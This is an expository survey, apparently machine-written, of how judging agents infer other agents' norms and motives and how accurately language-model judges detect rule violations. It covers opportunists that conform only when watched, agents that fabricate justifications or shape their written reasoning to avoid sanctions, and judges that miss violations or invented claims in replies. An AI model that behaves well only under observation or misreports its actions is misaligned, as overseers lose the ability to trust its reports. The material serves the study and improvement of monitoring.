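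The paper is conceptual and has no experiment. Slavkovik and colleagues considered building a small system but decided they would learn no more about the design's weaknesses from it than from analysis. Nobody knows, then, how often such a system would classify violations correctly. They also assume that there is one set of norms, agents can give reasons, and the institution makes no mistakes.

Even a correct classification can leave the agent's reasons unknown, as their model of the activist's choice illustrates. The activist's reasons for posting openly rather than obeying the ban have a total weight of 8: 3 for public health, 3 for the pressure that a visible protest creates, and 2 for taking an open stance. The reasons against posting, such as the risk of losing the account, have a weight of 3. Posting is acceptable to the activist because 8 is at least 3. If the activist cared nothing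 for public health, the total would be 5 and posting would still be acceptable, so the same post could come from someone who does not believe in its stated cause.

The system does not attempt this analysis for conforming actions. It labels them all "obedient", so an agent that complies because of the ban gets the same label as one that complies because it fears the mail log.

### Conforming and complying

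A distinction from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz separates these two agents. As Hass explains in *The Methods of Normativity* (2017), someone *complies* with a reason when they do what it requires because of that reason, and merely *conforms* to it when they do what it requires for some other reason. For example, someone who promised to help a friend move house complies with the promise if they help because they promised, but only conforms to it if they help because they want to see the new flat.

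A norm check based only on behaviour can't show whether an agent acted because of the norm or for other reasons, so the verdict "conforming" covers both cases. The technical literature often uses "compliance" for what Raz would call conformity. An action can be "strongly compliant" in AOPL, and a business process "fully compliant", whatever anyone's reasons are. The distinction also doesn't apply where no norm requires anything. For example, an office agent is permitted to ask for clearance but not required to.

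An agent often has two reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. For example, it might log what it sends both because the norm requires it and because it uses the log to find old documents. Hass argues that the idea of compliance raises problems about what anyone can know. Even someone with full access to the agent's workings would find a case like this hard to settle.

The purpose of a norm is not always compliance, either. Hass mentions a promise to take care of someone out of love. A person who provides the care only because they promised has not kept this promise. By contrast, the firm mainly wants the sending ban to keep its documents inside, and an agent that conforms out of fear does that just as well as one that complies.

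The firm still has reason to care why an agent refuses, because the reason determines when it will stop refusing. If the judging agent stops reading the mail log, the agent that fears the log will stop refusing, but the agent that complies with the ban will continue.

### What people infer from violations and conforming acts

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews work by Uttich and Lombrozo, who propose that behaviour that violates a norm changes an observer's view of another person's mind more than behaviour that conforms to one. They use this to explain a result by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In Knobe's story, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme and says he does not care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment,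 only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. On Uttich and Lombrozo's account, ignoring a harm breaks a norm and therefore seems to reveal something about the chairman, whereas anyone would go ahead with something beneficial.

*Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1961 experiment in which Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen tested a related idea. Each participant saw one of four recordings of a man interviewing to be either a submariner, who would live in close contact with many people, or an astronaut, who would spend days alone in a capsule. Everyone involved understood that the first job called for an extravert and the second for an introvert. The man described himself as an extravert in half the recordings and as an introvert in the other half. The participants then estimated what share of his answers would be extraverted if he were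 telling the complete truth.

| Job | Said he was an extravert | Said he was an introvert |
|---|---|---|
| Astronaut (suits an introvert) | 91% | 71% |
| Submariner (suits an extravert) | 71% | 45% |

The two applicants who said what the job called for got the same estimate, 71%, even though one had claimed to be an extravert and the other an introvert. This is presumably because anyone who wanted the job would have given those answers. The estimates for the two applicants who said the opposite of what the job called for were 46 percentage points apart.

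These results apply only partly to norm violations. A would-be astronaut who admits to enjoying company breaks no rule, and he hurts his own chances, which is a further reason to believe him. An agent that speeds to save time benefits from its violation. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that unexpected behaviour reveals more than expected behaviour, but it supports the claim about violations only to the extent that violations are unexpected.

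Later studies have also made the finding less certain. In *Role Performance and Person Perception*, Colomy and Rhoades report an experiment in which behaviour that fitted a role and behaviour that departed from it were about equally informative, with neither consistently more informative than the other. *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* criticises a 1972 study that had tried to extend the original result, because it varied people's occupations along with how they performed their roles, and the occupations alone could have produced its findings.

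People also draw conclusions from conformity when they know the situation called for it. In the first experiment in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), 51 students read a short essay about Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Some learned that the writer had chosen a side, and others that an instructor had assigned it.

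| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The assignment only halved the difference. Jones and Harris concluded that people take constraints into account, though perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

*Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) defends the students. An assigned essay would be worthless as evidence of the writer's views only if everyone wrote what they were told to. In a 1980 study the paper cites, fewer than 70% of students told to write in support of a controversial school policy did so. If opponents of a policy are more likely to refuse, supporters will be overrepresented among those who write in its favour.

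Walker and colleagues express this in a model where the probability *a* of an action depends on the situation's pressure *s* and the person's disposition *d*:

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

In their example, a museum visitor with *d* = 1 puts money in the donation jar 73% of the time when there is no pressure (*s* = 0). If a member of staff watches the jar, *s* rises to 1.5 and the same visitor donates 92% of the time. A less generous visitor with *d* = −1 donates 27% of the time without the pressure and 62% with it. A donation is thus 2.7 times as likely to come from the generous visitor as from the other when nobody is watching, but only 1.5 times as likely when someone is. For refusals, the gap widens under pressure, with the less generous visitor 2.7 times as likely to refuse when nobody is watching and 5 times as likely when someone is.

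Pressure to conform makes conforming acts less informative about the judged agent and violations more informative. This follows from the probabilities rather than from human psychology, so it also holds when the judge is an artificial agent.

### How much one verdict should change an estimate

A judging agent can apply the same reasoning to norms. As a made-up example, suppose there are two kinds of agent. *Committed* agents conform 98% of the time, whether or not anyone is watching. *Opportunists* conform 90% of the time when watched. The judging agent starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely.

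By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an agent is committed after one conforming act is

0.98 × 0.5 / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.52.

Committed agents violate the norm 2% of the time and opportunists 10%, so if an agent is equally likely to be either type, the probability that it is committed after one violation is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.17. Suppose that opportunists conform only 40% of the time when they think nobody is watching, while committed agents still conform 98% of the time. After one conforming act in that situation, the probability that the agent is committed is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.40) = 0.71.

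| What the judging agent has seen | Probability that the agent is committed |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| One conforming act, watched | 0.52 |
| Ten conforming acts, watched | 0.70 |
| One violation, watched | 0.17 |
| One conforming act, when the agent thinks it is unwatched | 0.71 |

Each watched conforming act multiplies the odds of commitment by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, while a violation divides them by 5, so it takes 19 watched conforming acts to make up for one violation. One conforming act by an agent that thinks it is unwatched raises the odds slightly more than ten watched ones together.

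What a verdict reveals depends on whether the judged agent believes anyone is watching. If an opportunist suspects a hidden observer, it will behave as it does in the open, and its good conduct is again worth 0.52. Criado and Such's method of reconstructing robots' moves along corridors without cameras could help, because it shows what the robots did where they might have expected to go unseen.

The figure for ten acts assumes that each act is a separate piece of evidence. If a script makes all ten log entries automatically, they are no better evidence than one entry, and may reveal nothing about the agent. Conduct in varied situations is more useful. According to the textbook's account of attribution, behaviour that changes with the situation is probably caused by the situation. Ten conforming acts under ten kinds of temptation are therefore better evidence than ten in the same ordinary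 situation.

Violations are more informative in this example because both kinds of agent nearly always conform. Conforming acts can be more informative when a norm is hard to follow. If committed agents manage to follow it only 60% of the time and opportunists 5%, one conforming act raises the probability of commitment from 0.50 to 0.92, while one violation lowers it only to 0.30.

A violation can count in an agent's favour. Suppose that well-designed guide dogs disobey a dangerous command 95% of the time and badly designed ones 30% of the time. A dog that disobeys such a command breaks the norm of obedience, but its disobedience raises the probability that it is well designed from 0.50 to 0.76. A judging agent that lowered its opinion after every violation would learn to prefer dogs that obey dangerous commands.

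The calculation also treats the verdicts as correct. Suppose the judging agent detects every violation but also wrongly reports a violation in 5% of conforming cases. Committed agents then receive the verdict "violating" 6.9% of the time and opportunists 14.5%. After one such verdict, the probability that the agent is committed is 0.32 instead of 0.17. Most of the violations reported against committed agents would be the judging agent's mistakes.

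There may also be more than two kinds of agent. An agent might conform because it is committed to a different set of norms that happens to allow the same actions. Such an agent will stop conforming when the two sets conflict.

### Whether asking for reasons fills the gap

The judging agent could ask another agent why it acted as it did instead of inferring the reason. Some answers are easy to check because they concern facts outside the agent. If a taxi claims that its passenger was ill, the hospital may have a record of the arrival. If an office agent says that it never received the sending ban, the firm can look up which rules it installed.

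There may be nothing to check a claim about motive against, as when an agent says it refused to send a document because of the ban. Slavkovik and colleagues require at least that an argument be relevant, fit the account of what happened, and not contradict reliable evidence, but a well-constructed lie meets all three conditions. Their system also gives agents a reason to lie. An agent that sped to save time could gain by inventing an emergency, because the system may waive the sanction for an accepted justification and reduce it for an accepted excuse.

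*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) analyses what others can learn from a report that nobody can contradict. In the paper's main example, one agency tests an athlete's first blood sample and a second agency tests the only one left. If the second agency does not care about the truth, it will report whatever benefits it, because no evidence remains that could expose a lie, and others learn nothing from its report. The first agency knows this, so it does not expect the second test to confirm an honest result or expose a false one, and it has no incentive to be honest either.

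When nobody else can examine an agent's motives, its own account of them is similar to the second agency's report. Strulovici's result depends on assuming that the people who report have no ethical motive. An agent with some commitment to honesty would give informative answers. But to rely on them, the judging agent would already have to know of that commitment, which is close to what it was trying to find out.

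Reading an agent's written reasoning does not solve the problem if the agent has an incentive to shape what it writes. A judging agent that sanctions others based on what they admit creates such an incentive, because they can avoid sanctions by leaving things out.

Strulovici finds that the prospects for truthful reporting are better when others can re-examine the evidence, as with a mathematical proof or a repeatable experiment. Even agents without ethical motives can then be led to report truthfully if they are paid when later findings confirm their reports and penalised otherwise. A stated motive can become evidence of this kind if it implies something about future behaviour.

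Suppose both office agents say they refused to send the document because of the ban. The judging agent can first arrange for each to receive a cleared document that the outsider has asked for. An agent that actually refused for an unrelated reason, such as having lost the outsider's address, probably won't send this one either. The agent that feared the mail log and the agent that respects the ban will both send it. To tell those two apart, the judging agent has to let them believe that nobody reads the log any more, then see whether each sends an uncleared document. If they recognise the test, both will refuse again.

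## Can the judging agent work out which norms the other agent follows?

Suppose an agent on loan from a partner firm sends uncleared meeting notes to outsiders every Monday and logs each message within minutes. Each message violates the judging agent's norms. The visiting agent may have the same ban on sending documents out and be ignoring it, or it may have a looser norm that protects contracts and customer lists but allows meeting notes to be shared. The verdict is the same either way, but an agent that ignores the ban might send a contract next, while one that follows the looser norm will not.

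If the partner firm publishes its rules, the judging agent can look them up and judge by those as well as by its own. Otherwise it has to infer them. Unlike checking behaviour against known norms, this means looking for norms that would explain the behaviour, and there are usually many. For example, the Monday messages fit a norm that exempts meeting notes, a norm that exempts anything logged, or the absence of any norm about outsiders. The judging agent also can't infer a norm against something the other agent never wants to do, because the other agent would behave the same way without it.

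A regularity may also have no norm behind it. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, use the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. The landscape explains the pattern. They count a regularity as a norm only if the members of a group sustain it by how they treat those who conform and those who don't, and if similar groups could have settled on something else. In survey data they cite from over 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. A judging agent that can observe several groups in similar circumstances can make the same comparison.

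### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, propose a method that works even if nobody breaks a norm or punishes anyone. It requires a plan library, which lists the ways of breaking each task down into smaller tasks and finally into single actions. The method has five steps:

1. From the observed actions, a plan recogniser works out which goal the agent is pursuing.
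2. A planner generates the other plans that would have reached the same goal from the same starting point.
3. Anything that occurs in an alternative plan but not in the observed one becomes a candidate prohibition, because the agent could have done it and did not.
4. Anything the agent did becomes a candidate obligation and cannot be a prohibition.
5. The program repeats this for further observations and deletes the candidates that they contradict.

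One example is a ban on passing through London on any journey. Suppose an agent travels from Aberdeen to Paris via Amsterdam when it could have gone via London. The judging agent then treats passing through London as a candidate prohibition and passing through Amsterdam as a candidate obligation. If the travelling agent goes via Brussels next time, the judging agent can rule out the obligation, but London may still be forbidden. A single trip through London would permanently rule out the prohibition.

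This works only if agents never violate their norms, so Oren and Meneguzzi add a version that counts how often the behaviour fitted each candidate norm and how often it contradicted it. The program accepts a norm if the ratio of the first count to the second exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and each journey has one possible route through London. If an agent avoided London on 18 trips and passed through it on 2, the program would still accept a ban on passing through London, because 18/2 is 9. However, the program also accepts any prohibition that has no counterexample, even if nothing supports it. An agent that has never had a reason to go near Rome therefore appears to be forbidden from going there.

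There is little evidence of how well the method works. Oren and Meneguzzi describe one unpublished test of a simpler version, on a simulated road network with norms such as a ban on left turns. When all the drivers complied, a newly arrived agent identified the prohibitions and obligations, but with few observations it also inferred many obligations that did not exist. Oren and Meneguzzi give no figures and do not report a test with drivers who broke the norms.

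They also list situations that produce false prohibitions. If a place can be reached only through two forbidden places, it looks forbidden too. The problem is more serious when some actions take more time or effort than others, because the program cannot distinguish a forbidden road from one that everybody avoids for taking twice as long.

### How much a run of choices reveals

Bayesian inference deals with costs by asking how likely the agent would have been to behave this way without the norm. As a made-up example, suppose the visiting agent can deliver a document to a colleague by email, shared folder or chat. All three are equally good, but it never uses chat. The judging agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that a norm forbids chat. If there is such a norm and the visitor always follows it, the visitor will avoid chat every time. If there is no norm, it will avoid chat two times out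 of three. After *n* deliveries without chat, Bayes' theorem gives

P(norm) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (2/3)ⁿ).

Now suppose that chat is so slow that the visitor would use it for only 1% of deliveries even if it were allowed. The term 2/3 then becomes 0.99, and the judging agent learns almost nothing from the same observations.

| Deliveries without chat | All options equally good | Chat costlier |
|---|---|---|
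| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

The calculation can also allow for violations. If an agent that holds the norm breaks it 5% of the time, ten deliveries without chat raise the probability to 0.79 instead of 0.86. If the visitor then uses chat for the eleventh delivery, the probability falls to 0.37.

When a judging agent tries to judge the visitor by the visitor's own norms, an action that would violate the inferred norm is also evidence that the norm does not exist. In this example, once the visitor appears to have broken the norm, it is more likely than not that the visitor was free to use chat all along. The judging agent therefore needs other evidence, such as a published rule or a colleague's objection, to support the verdict "violating".

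### Separating norms from desires

The visitor might also avoid chat because it dislikes chat. More observations of the same agent cannot distinguish a norm from a strong dislike, because both produce the same behaviour. Observing other agents can help, because agents in a group usually share norms but differ in their desires. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given agent dislikes chat enough never to use it. Ten deliveries without chat by one agent then raise the probability of a norm from 0.10 to only 0.49. If five agents each make two of those deliveries, it rises to 0.78. But observing other agents helps only with shared norms. If the visitor's owner gave it a rule that no other agent has, the rule will look like a personal dislike.

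In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested whether people reason about norms and desires this way. They showed 200 people in the United States two illustrated stories. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, who has been watching unnoticed, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

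For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm and the characters' desires were, and how likely each action would be given those norms and desires. Tan and Ong fed these estimates into several Bayesian models to calculate what an observer should conclude from the actions. They then compared the results with the average conclusions of about 50 other participants. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's results rose and fell exactly in line with people's judgements.

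| Model | Correlation, tray story | Correlation, litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect actions independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The participants thought the norm less likely to exist after someone broke it, but raised their estimate if the onlooker objected. The correlations do not clearly favour any of the first three models, since the models' order in the tray story is reversed in the litter story. Tan and Ong prefer the first model mainly because of the participants' other estimates. The participants expected a norm to change both what someone wanted and what someone with given desires would do.

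Many participants were nearly certain of both norms before they saw anyone act. The experiment therefore shows more about how people lose confidence in a familiar norm than about how they learn an unfamiliar one. It also cannot show whether the participants' conclusions were correct, because nobody had decided which norms held in the stories.

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the real norms. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a simulation in which agents gather apples near a river that gradually gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, they had to stay away from apples in other agents' territory, and cleaners had to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A new agent observed them for 300 time steps and updated its belief in each of 68 candidate norms. These candidates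 can form 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) different sets, so the program assessed each norm as if it were the only one.

By the end, the new agent had found 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it was at least 95% sure of were real. One of the false norms forbade agents to move while more than 55% of the river was dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody had ever moved under those conditions. This is the same error as in the example of the traveller who never went near Rome. The new agent also accepted overlapping rules, such as versions of one norm with different pollution thresholds, because it did not consider that one rule might already explain the evidence for another.

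The new agent made the opposite mistake about a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The duty was hard to fulfil because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and the new agent often concluded that the duty didn't exist. Its confidence averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. An agent that judged others by what it had learned in this way would excuse some real violations and report many actions that broke no rule.

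### What sanctions add

Inconvenience, taste or lack of opportunity can explain why nobody uses chat, but not why a colleague objects when somebody does. Suppose colleagues reprimand half of all uses of chat if a norm forbids it, and 2% if there is no norm. One reprimand then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 25, about as much as eight deliveries without chat do when all the options are equally good. If chat is slow, the reprimand provides just as much evidence of a norm, but deliveries without chat provide almost none.

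A reprimand follows an apparent violation, and that violation is evidence against the norm. With the earlier figures, the probability that the norm exists falls from 0.10 to 0.02 when an agent uses chat, then rises to 0.29 when a colleague objects. Tan and Ong found the same fall and rise in people's judgements.

A reprimand is evidence about the norms of the agent that gives it. The agent that receives it may never have held the norm, so to learn a visiting agent's norms, the judging agent should watch what the visitor objects to when others act.

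An agent can also infer the wrong norm from a sanction. Nathan Lloyd and Peter Lewis (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) cite studies in which many sanctions came from errors, delayed reactions or blind revenge. Some agents punish whoever punished them. Others misperceive what happened and penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. An agent that belongs to several groups may also be sanctioned under one group's norm for following another's. Lloyd and Lewis suggest that an agent should model the punisher's beliefs and motives before it infers a norm from a punishment. They outline how to do this in a formal logic but do not test it.

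Anagnou and Salge propose testing this more directly by removing the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another and seeing whether the regularity disappears. If it does, the agents' reactions were sustaining it. If it persists, the environment may be responsible, or the agents may have internalised a norm that others once enforced. Researchers can run this test in a simulation, but a judging agent in an office can hardly stop its colleagues from reacting to one another.

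### A language model joins a debate

Real groups often punish violations with silence or exclusion, which doesn't identify the broken rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models could learn norms under these conditions. Two copies of GPT-5 nano discussed difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test while following a hidden norm. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, could see their answers and reasoning only if its own message satisfied the norm. Otherwise they replied "No response."

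Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 arbitrary norms so that the newcomer could not know them from training. One required a smiley face in every message, another required the invented word "plok" in place of "therefore", and a third limited messages to fewer than 30 words. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the 50 debates went on.

When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates, it rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also largely failed in the same set-up. The instructions may partly explain these results. They told the newcomer to find constructive ways of restarting the dialogue if others would not engage, but did not mention that there might be a norm. The experiment therefore tested both whether a model would notice a norm and whether it could work out what the norm was.

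Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edited the newcomer's messages before they were sent. They tried several designs, each with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. The most reliable design made messages resemble the other agents' transcripts, without stating a rule, and satisfied the norm 61% of the time on average. Another design, which wrote down the rule before applying it, succeeded 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

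A judging agent needs the written rule because it has to apply the norm to another agent's behaviour rather than just conform to it. But the success rates only roughly show how well the models inferred rules. Norms that required using a word an exact number of times had a success rate of 17%, and a model can know such a rule and still miscount.

In a further test, individual members of the group also had habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these along with the norm, and it copied the most habits in the set-ups where it followed the norm best. It copied somewhat fewer in designs that took refusals into account. The written rules also mixed habits with the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the inferred rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

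Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told it about the limit. They also gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them would use up much of the limit. Both accuracy and norm-following dropped steeply in nearly all set-ups, by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits and had too few words left. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, according to research they cite.

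These results come from a single newcomer, one set of exam questions, and mostly small models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a study with some of the same researchers, tested stronger models in a different setting. A newcomer moved around a simulated place, such as a café, with five to nine other agents and one of 50 hidden norms. Whenever an agent broke the norm, a red cross marked it for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

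Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, it succeeded in 90.7% of trials, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. Li and colleagues also retested the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, after giving all the other agents an unrelated habit that drew no sanction. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight. Therefore, not all language models show the confusion seen in the debates. Either the stronger model or the clearer sanctions could explain the difference.

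The models in Li and colleagues' study learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without being penalized, but gave up the belief only when it was penalized itself. Extra training on other norms raised a small model's success rate from 0% to at most 13.7%, but the model still barely learned from watching others. A judging agent that only watches a colleague gets no evidence from violations of its own, which these models learned from most.

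## How accurately do language models judge compliance?

Learning an unwritten norm is hard for language models, but a judging agent often has its norms in writing and only needs to apply them. A language model judge can read them in plain language, but someone must translate them into formal rules before a logic-based checker can use them.

An early study, *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024), gave three models ten household norms, such as a ban on children entering crawl spaces, and 80 computer-generated stories about a family. The prompt contained the norms, the story and an instruction to assume that events the story didn't mention had not happened. For each norm, the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" and support its answer with events from the story. Ye and Steinhardt similarly instruct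 their judge to consider only the listed norms and actions. The designer of a logic-based checker builds such conventions into the program, but a language model might not follow them.

A judge may also cite a rule that did not produce its verdict. Anyone can retrace a theorem prover's conclusions because it derives them from the rules it receives. A language model, however, generates both its verdict and its reason as text, so either can be right when the other is wrong. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao et al., 2026) describes a judge that assessed a call-centre assistant's polite goodbye after a transfer to a human. The judge correctly found no violation, but it applied the rule about transfers instead of the one about ending calls.

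A language model's verdicts can depend on the software that runs it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran a judge on the same 400 records with an older and a newer version of that software. The judge's verdict changed for 111 records when it saw only the customer's request and the final reply, and for 8 when it saw every step.

### Measuring a judge's errors

ChatGPT-4, the best model in the household study, agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 86% of checks. Yet it missed 51% of the violations, while wrongly reporting a violation in only 4% of the other cases. These rates imply that about a fifth of the checks involved a violation, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 80%. Accuracy alone therefore says little about a judge when violations are uncommon. Three other measures separate the errors:

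- *Recall* is the share of violations that the judge reports.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of conforming records that it reports as violations.
- *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct.

Suppose the office agents send 100 documents, and in 10 cases sending the document violates a norm. The judge reports 20 violations, of which 8 are real and 12 are not. Its recall is 8/10, or 80%, its false alarm rate is 12/90, or 13%, and its precision is 8/20, or 40%. If the agents sent 1,000 documents, still with 10 violations, and the judge kept the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would fall to 6%. A test set full of violations can therefore greatly overstate the judge's precision in an office where agents rarely violate norms.

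Recall has a weakness too, because a judge can achieve high recall by reporting nearly everything. Mohammadi therefore pairs each faulty record with a clean twin that differs only in the fault, and calculates *paired discrimination*:

Δ = share of faulty records reported − share of their clean twins reported.

If the judge reports a violation in 8 of the 10 violating sendings and in 1 of their 10 clean twins, Δ is 0.7. If it reports a violation in 8 of the twins instead of 1, Δ is 0. Its recall is 80% in both cases, but in the second it reports violations as often in the clean twins as in the violating sendings.

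### Everyday norms in text and pictures

Newer models answer most questions about familiar norms correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, on 30 short stories about norms such as knocking before entering and not littering, and on a four-panel comic strip version of each story. The models answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was, whether someone broke it and whether anyone scolded the violator.

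The models averaged 95% accuracy on the text and 84% on the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 99% and 93%. The hardest stories involved a *metanorm*, a norm about enforcing norms. In these, a bystander punished both the violator and others who had let the violation pass. Median accuracy on them was 75%, compared with 96% for stories about ordinary violations.

These scores probably overestimate how well the models would apply a firm's own rules. The stories were about 100 words long, and each concerned one widely known norm. A model can recognise littering as wrong from its training, but it needs the firm's rules to determine that a refund requires a manager's approval. The scores also combine all eight questions, so they do not give recall or precision for violations.

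### Violations that look like compliance

Yang and colleagues tested judges on business rules. Their benchmark, CompliBench, contains 318 simulated customer-service dialogues about flights, healthcare and insurance, with an average of 17 turns and about four planted violations each. They planted the violations by giving the simulated assistant incompatible versions of some guidelines. The judge received the original guidelines and had to identify, for each turn, which guideline applied and whether the assistant had violated it.

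The ranges below cover the three business areas. A compliant turn counts as correct only if the judge also names the right guideline.

| Judge | Compliant turns correct | Violating turns caught | Conversations with every turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
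| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column is a strict test because a judge that is right on 95% of turns, with independent errors, would get all 17 turns right in only 42% of conversations. In some errors, as with the polite goodbye, the judge chooses the wrong guideline but still reaches the correct verdict.

The planted violations were harder to detect than a random sample would be. Yang and colleagues kept a violation only if one language model confirmed that the assistant's behaviour had changed and another failed to detect that it broke the guideline. The judges in the table would therefore probably catch more of the violations in ordinary dialogues. The filter may also have kept some changes that did not break the guideline, in which case a judge's correct verdict was counted as an error.

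Fine-tuning can make a small model much better at catching violations. Qwen3-8B caught under a third of them at first. After training on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5, it caught more than GPT-5 did in all three areas, including the two it had not trained on. But the same procedure produced the training and test violations, so part of the gain may come from learning how that procedure alters a dialogue.

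Yang and colleagues also reviewed 464 of GPT-5's errors by hand. In 299 of them, GPT-5 had matched the turn to the wrong guideline. In the rest, it tended to be too strict with compliant turns, for example by demanding exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. It was too lenient with violating turns. In the airline dialogues, for example, it accepted an assistant that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a human.

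### Faults that the judge cannot see

A judge may also receive a record that does not show the fault. Mohammadi studied this with a simulated support desk, where an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility before paying a refund. A script that always follows this procedure produced 100 clean runs, and changing one thing in such runs produced 300 faulty ones. In some of the faulty runs, the agent paid the refund without checking eligibility but sent the customer the same final reply as in the clean run.

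The main judge was Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so when the judge saw only the request and the reply, it received the same text for each faulty run and its clean twin. Δ was therefore 0 for all four types. The judge still reported 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, because it tended to report certain replies whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it reported 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund.

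When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it reported all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. Because both the information and the instructions had changed, Mohammadi varied them separately in later runs. The table gives Δ for the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Instruction: judge the reply | Instruction: check each step |
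|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge could not detect these faults without seeing the agent's steps. When it could see them, how many of the less obvious faults it reported depended on its instructions. In one type of fault, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. The judge reported 6 of 50 such faults when told to assess the reply, and all 50 when told to check each step.

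However, the judge that checked each step often missed another type of fault, in which the agent followed the procedure but added an invented statement to its reply. The judge reported one such statement, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but it reported the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge reported no fault, with a stated confidence of 0.92.

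A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reported 397 of the 400 records. Its recall was 99%, which would look excellent in a test without clean runs, but it also reported all 100 clean runs in this test.

Even the larger judge, which raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, could have an actual false alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's reports of faults would be correct.

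Planted faults may also be easier to detect than real ones. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 operate the support desk for 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found that the model stopped too early in 13 of them. The judge that checked each step reported only 6 of the 13, although it had reported 44 of 50 planted faults of this type. In the other 7, the model looked up the order and then replied as though the case were resolved, a pattern that did not occur in any of the planted faults.

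### Missed violations in complete records

A judge can miss a violation even when the record shows it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks that came with rules, such as not emailing anyone the task did not authorise and not closing a ticket before its problem was solved. A program compared the agents' recorded actions with these rules and found 27 safety violations in over 2,000 records from five models.

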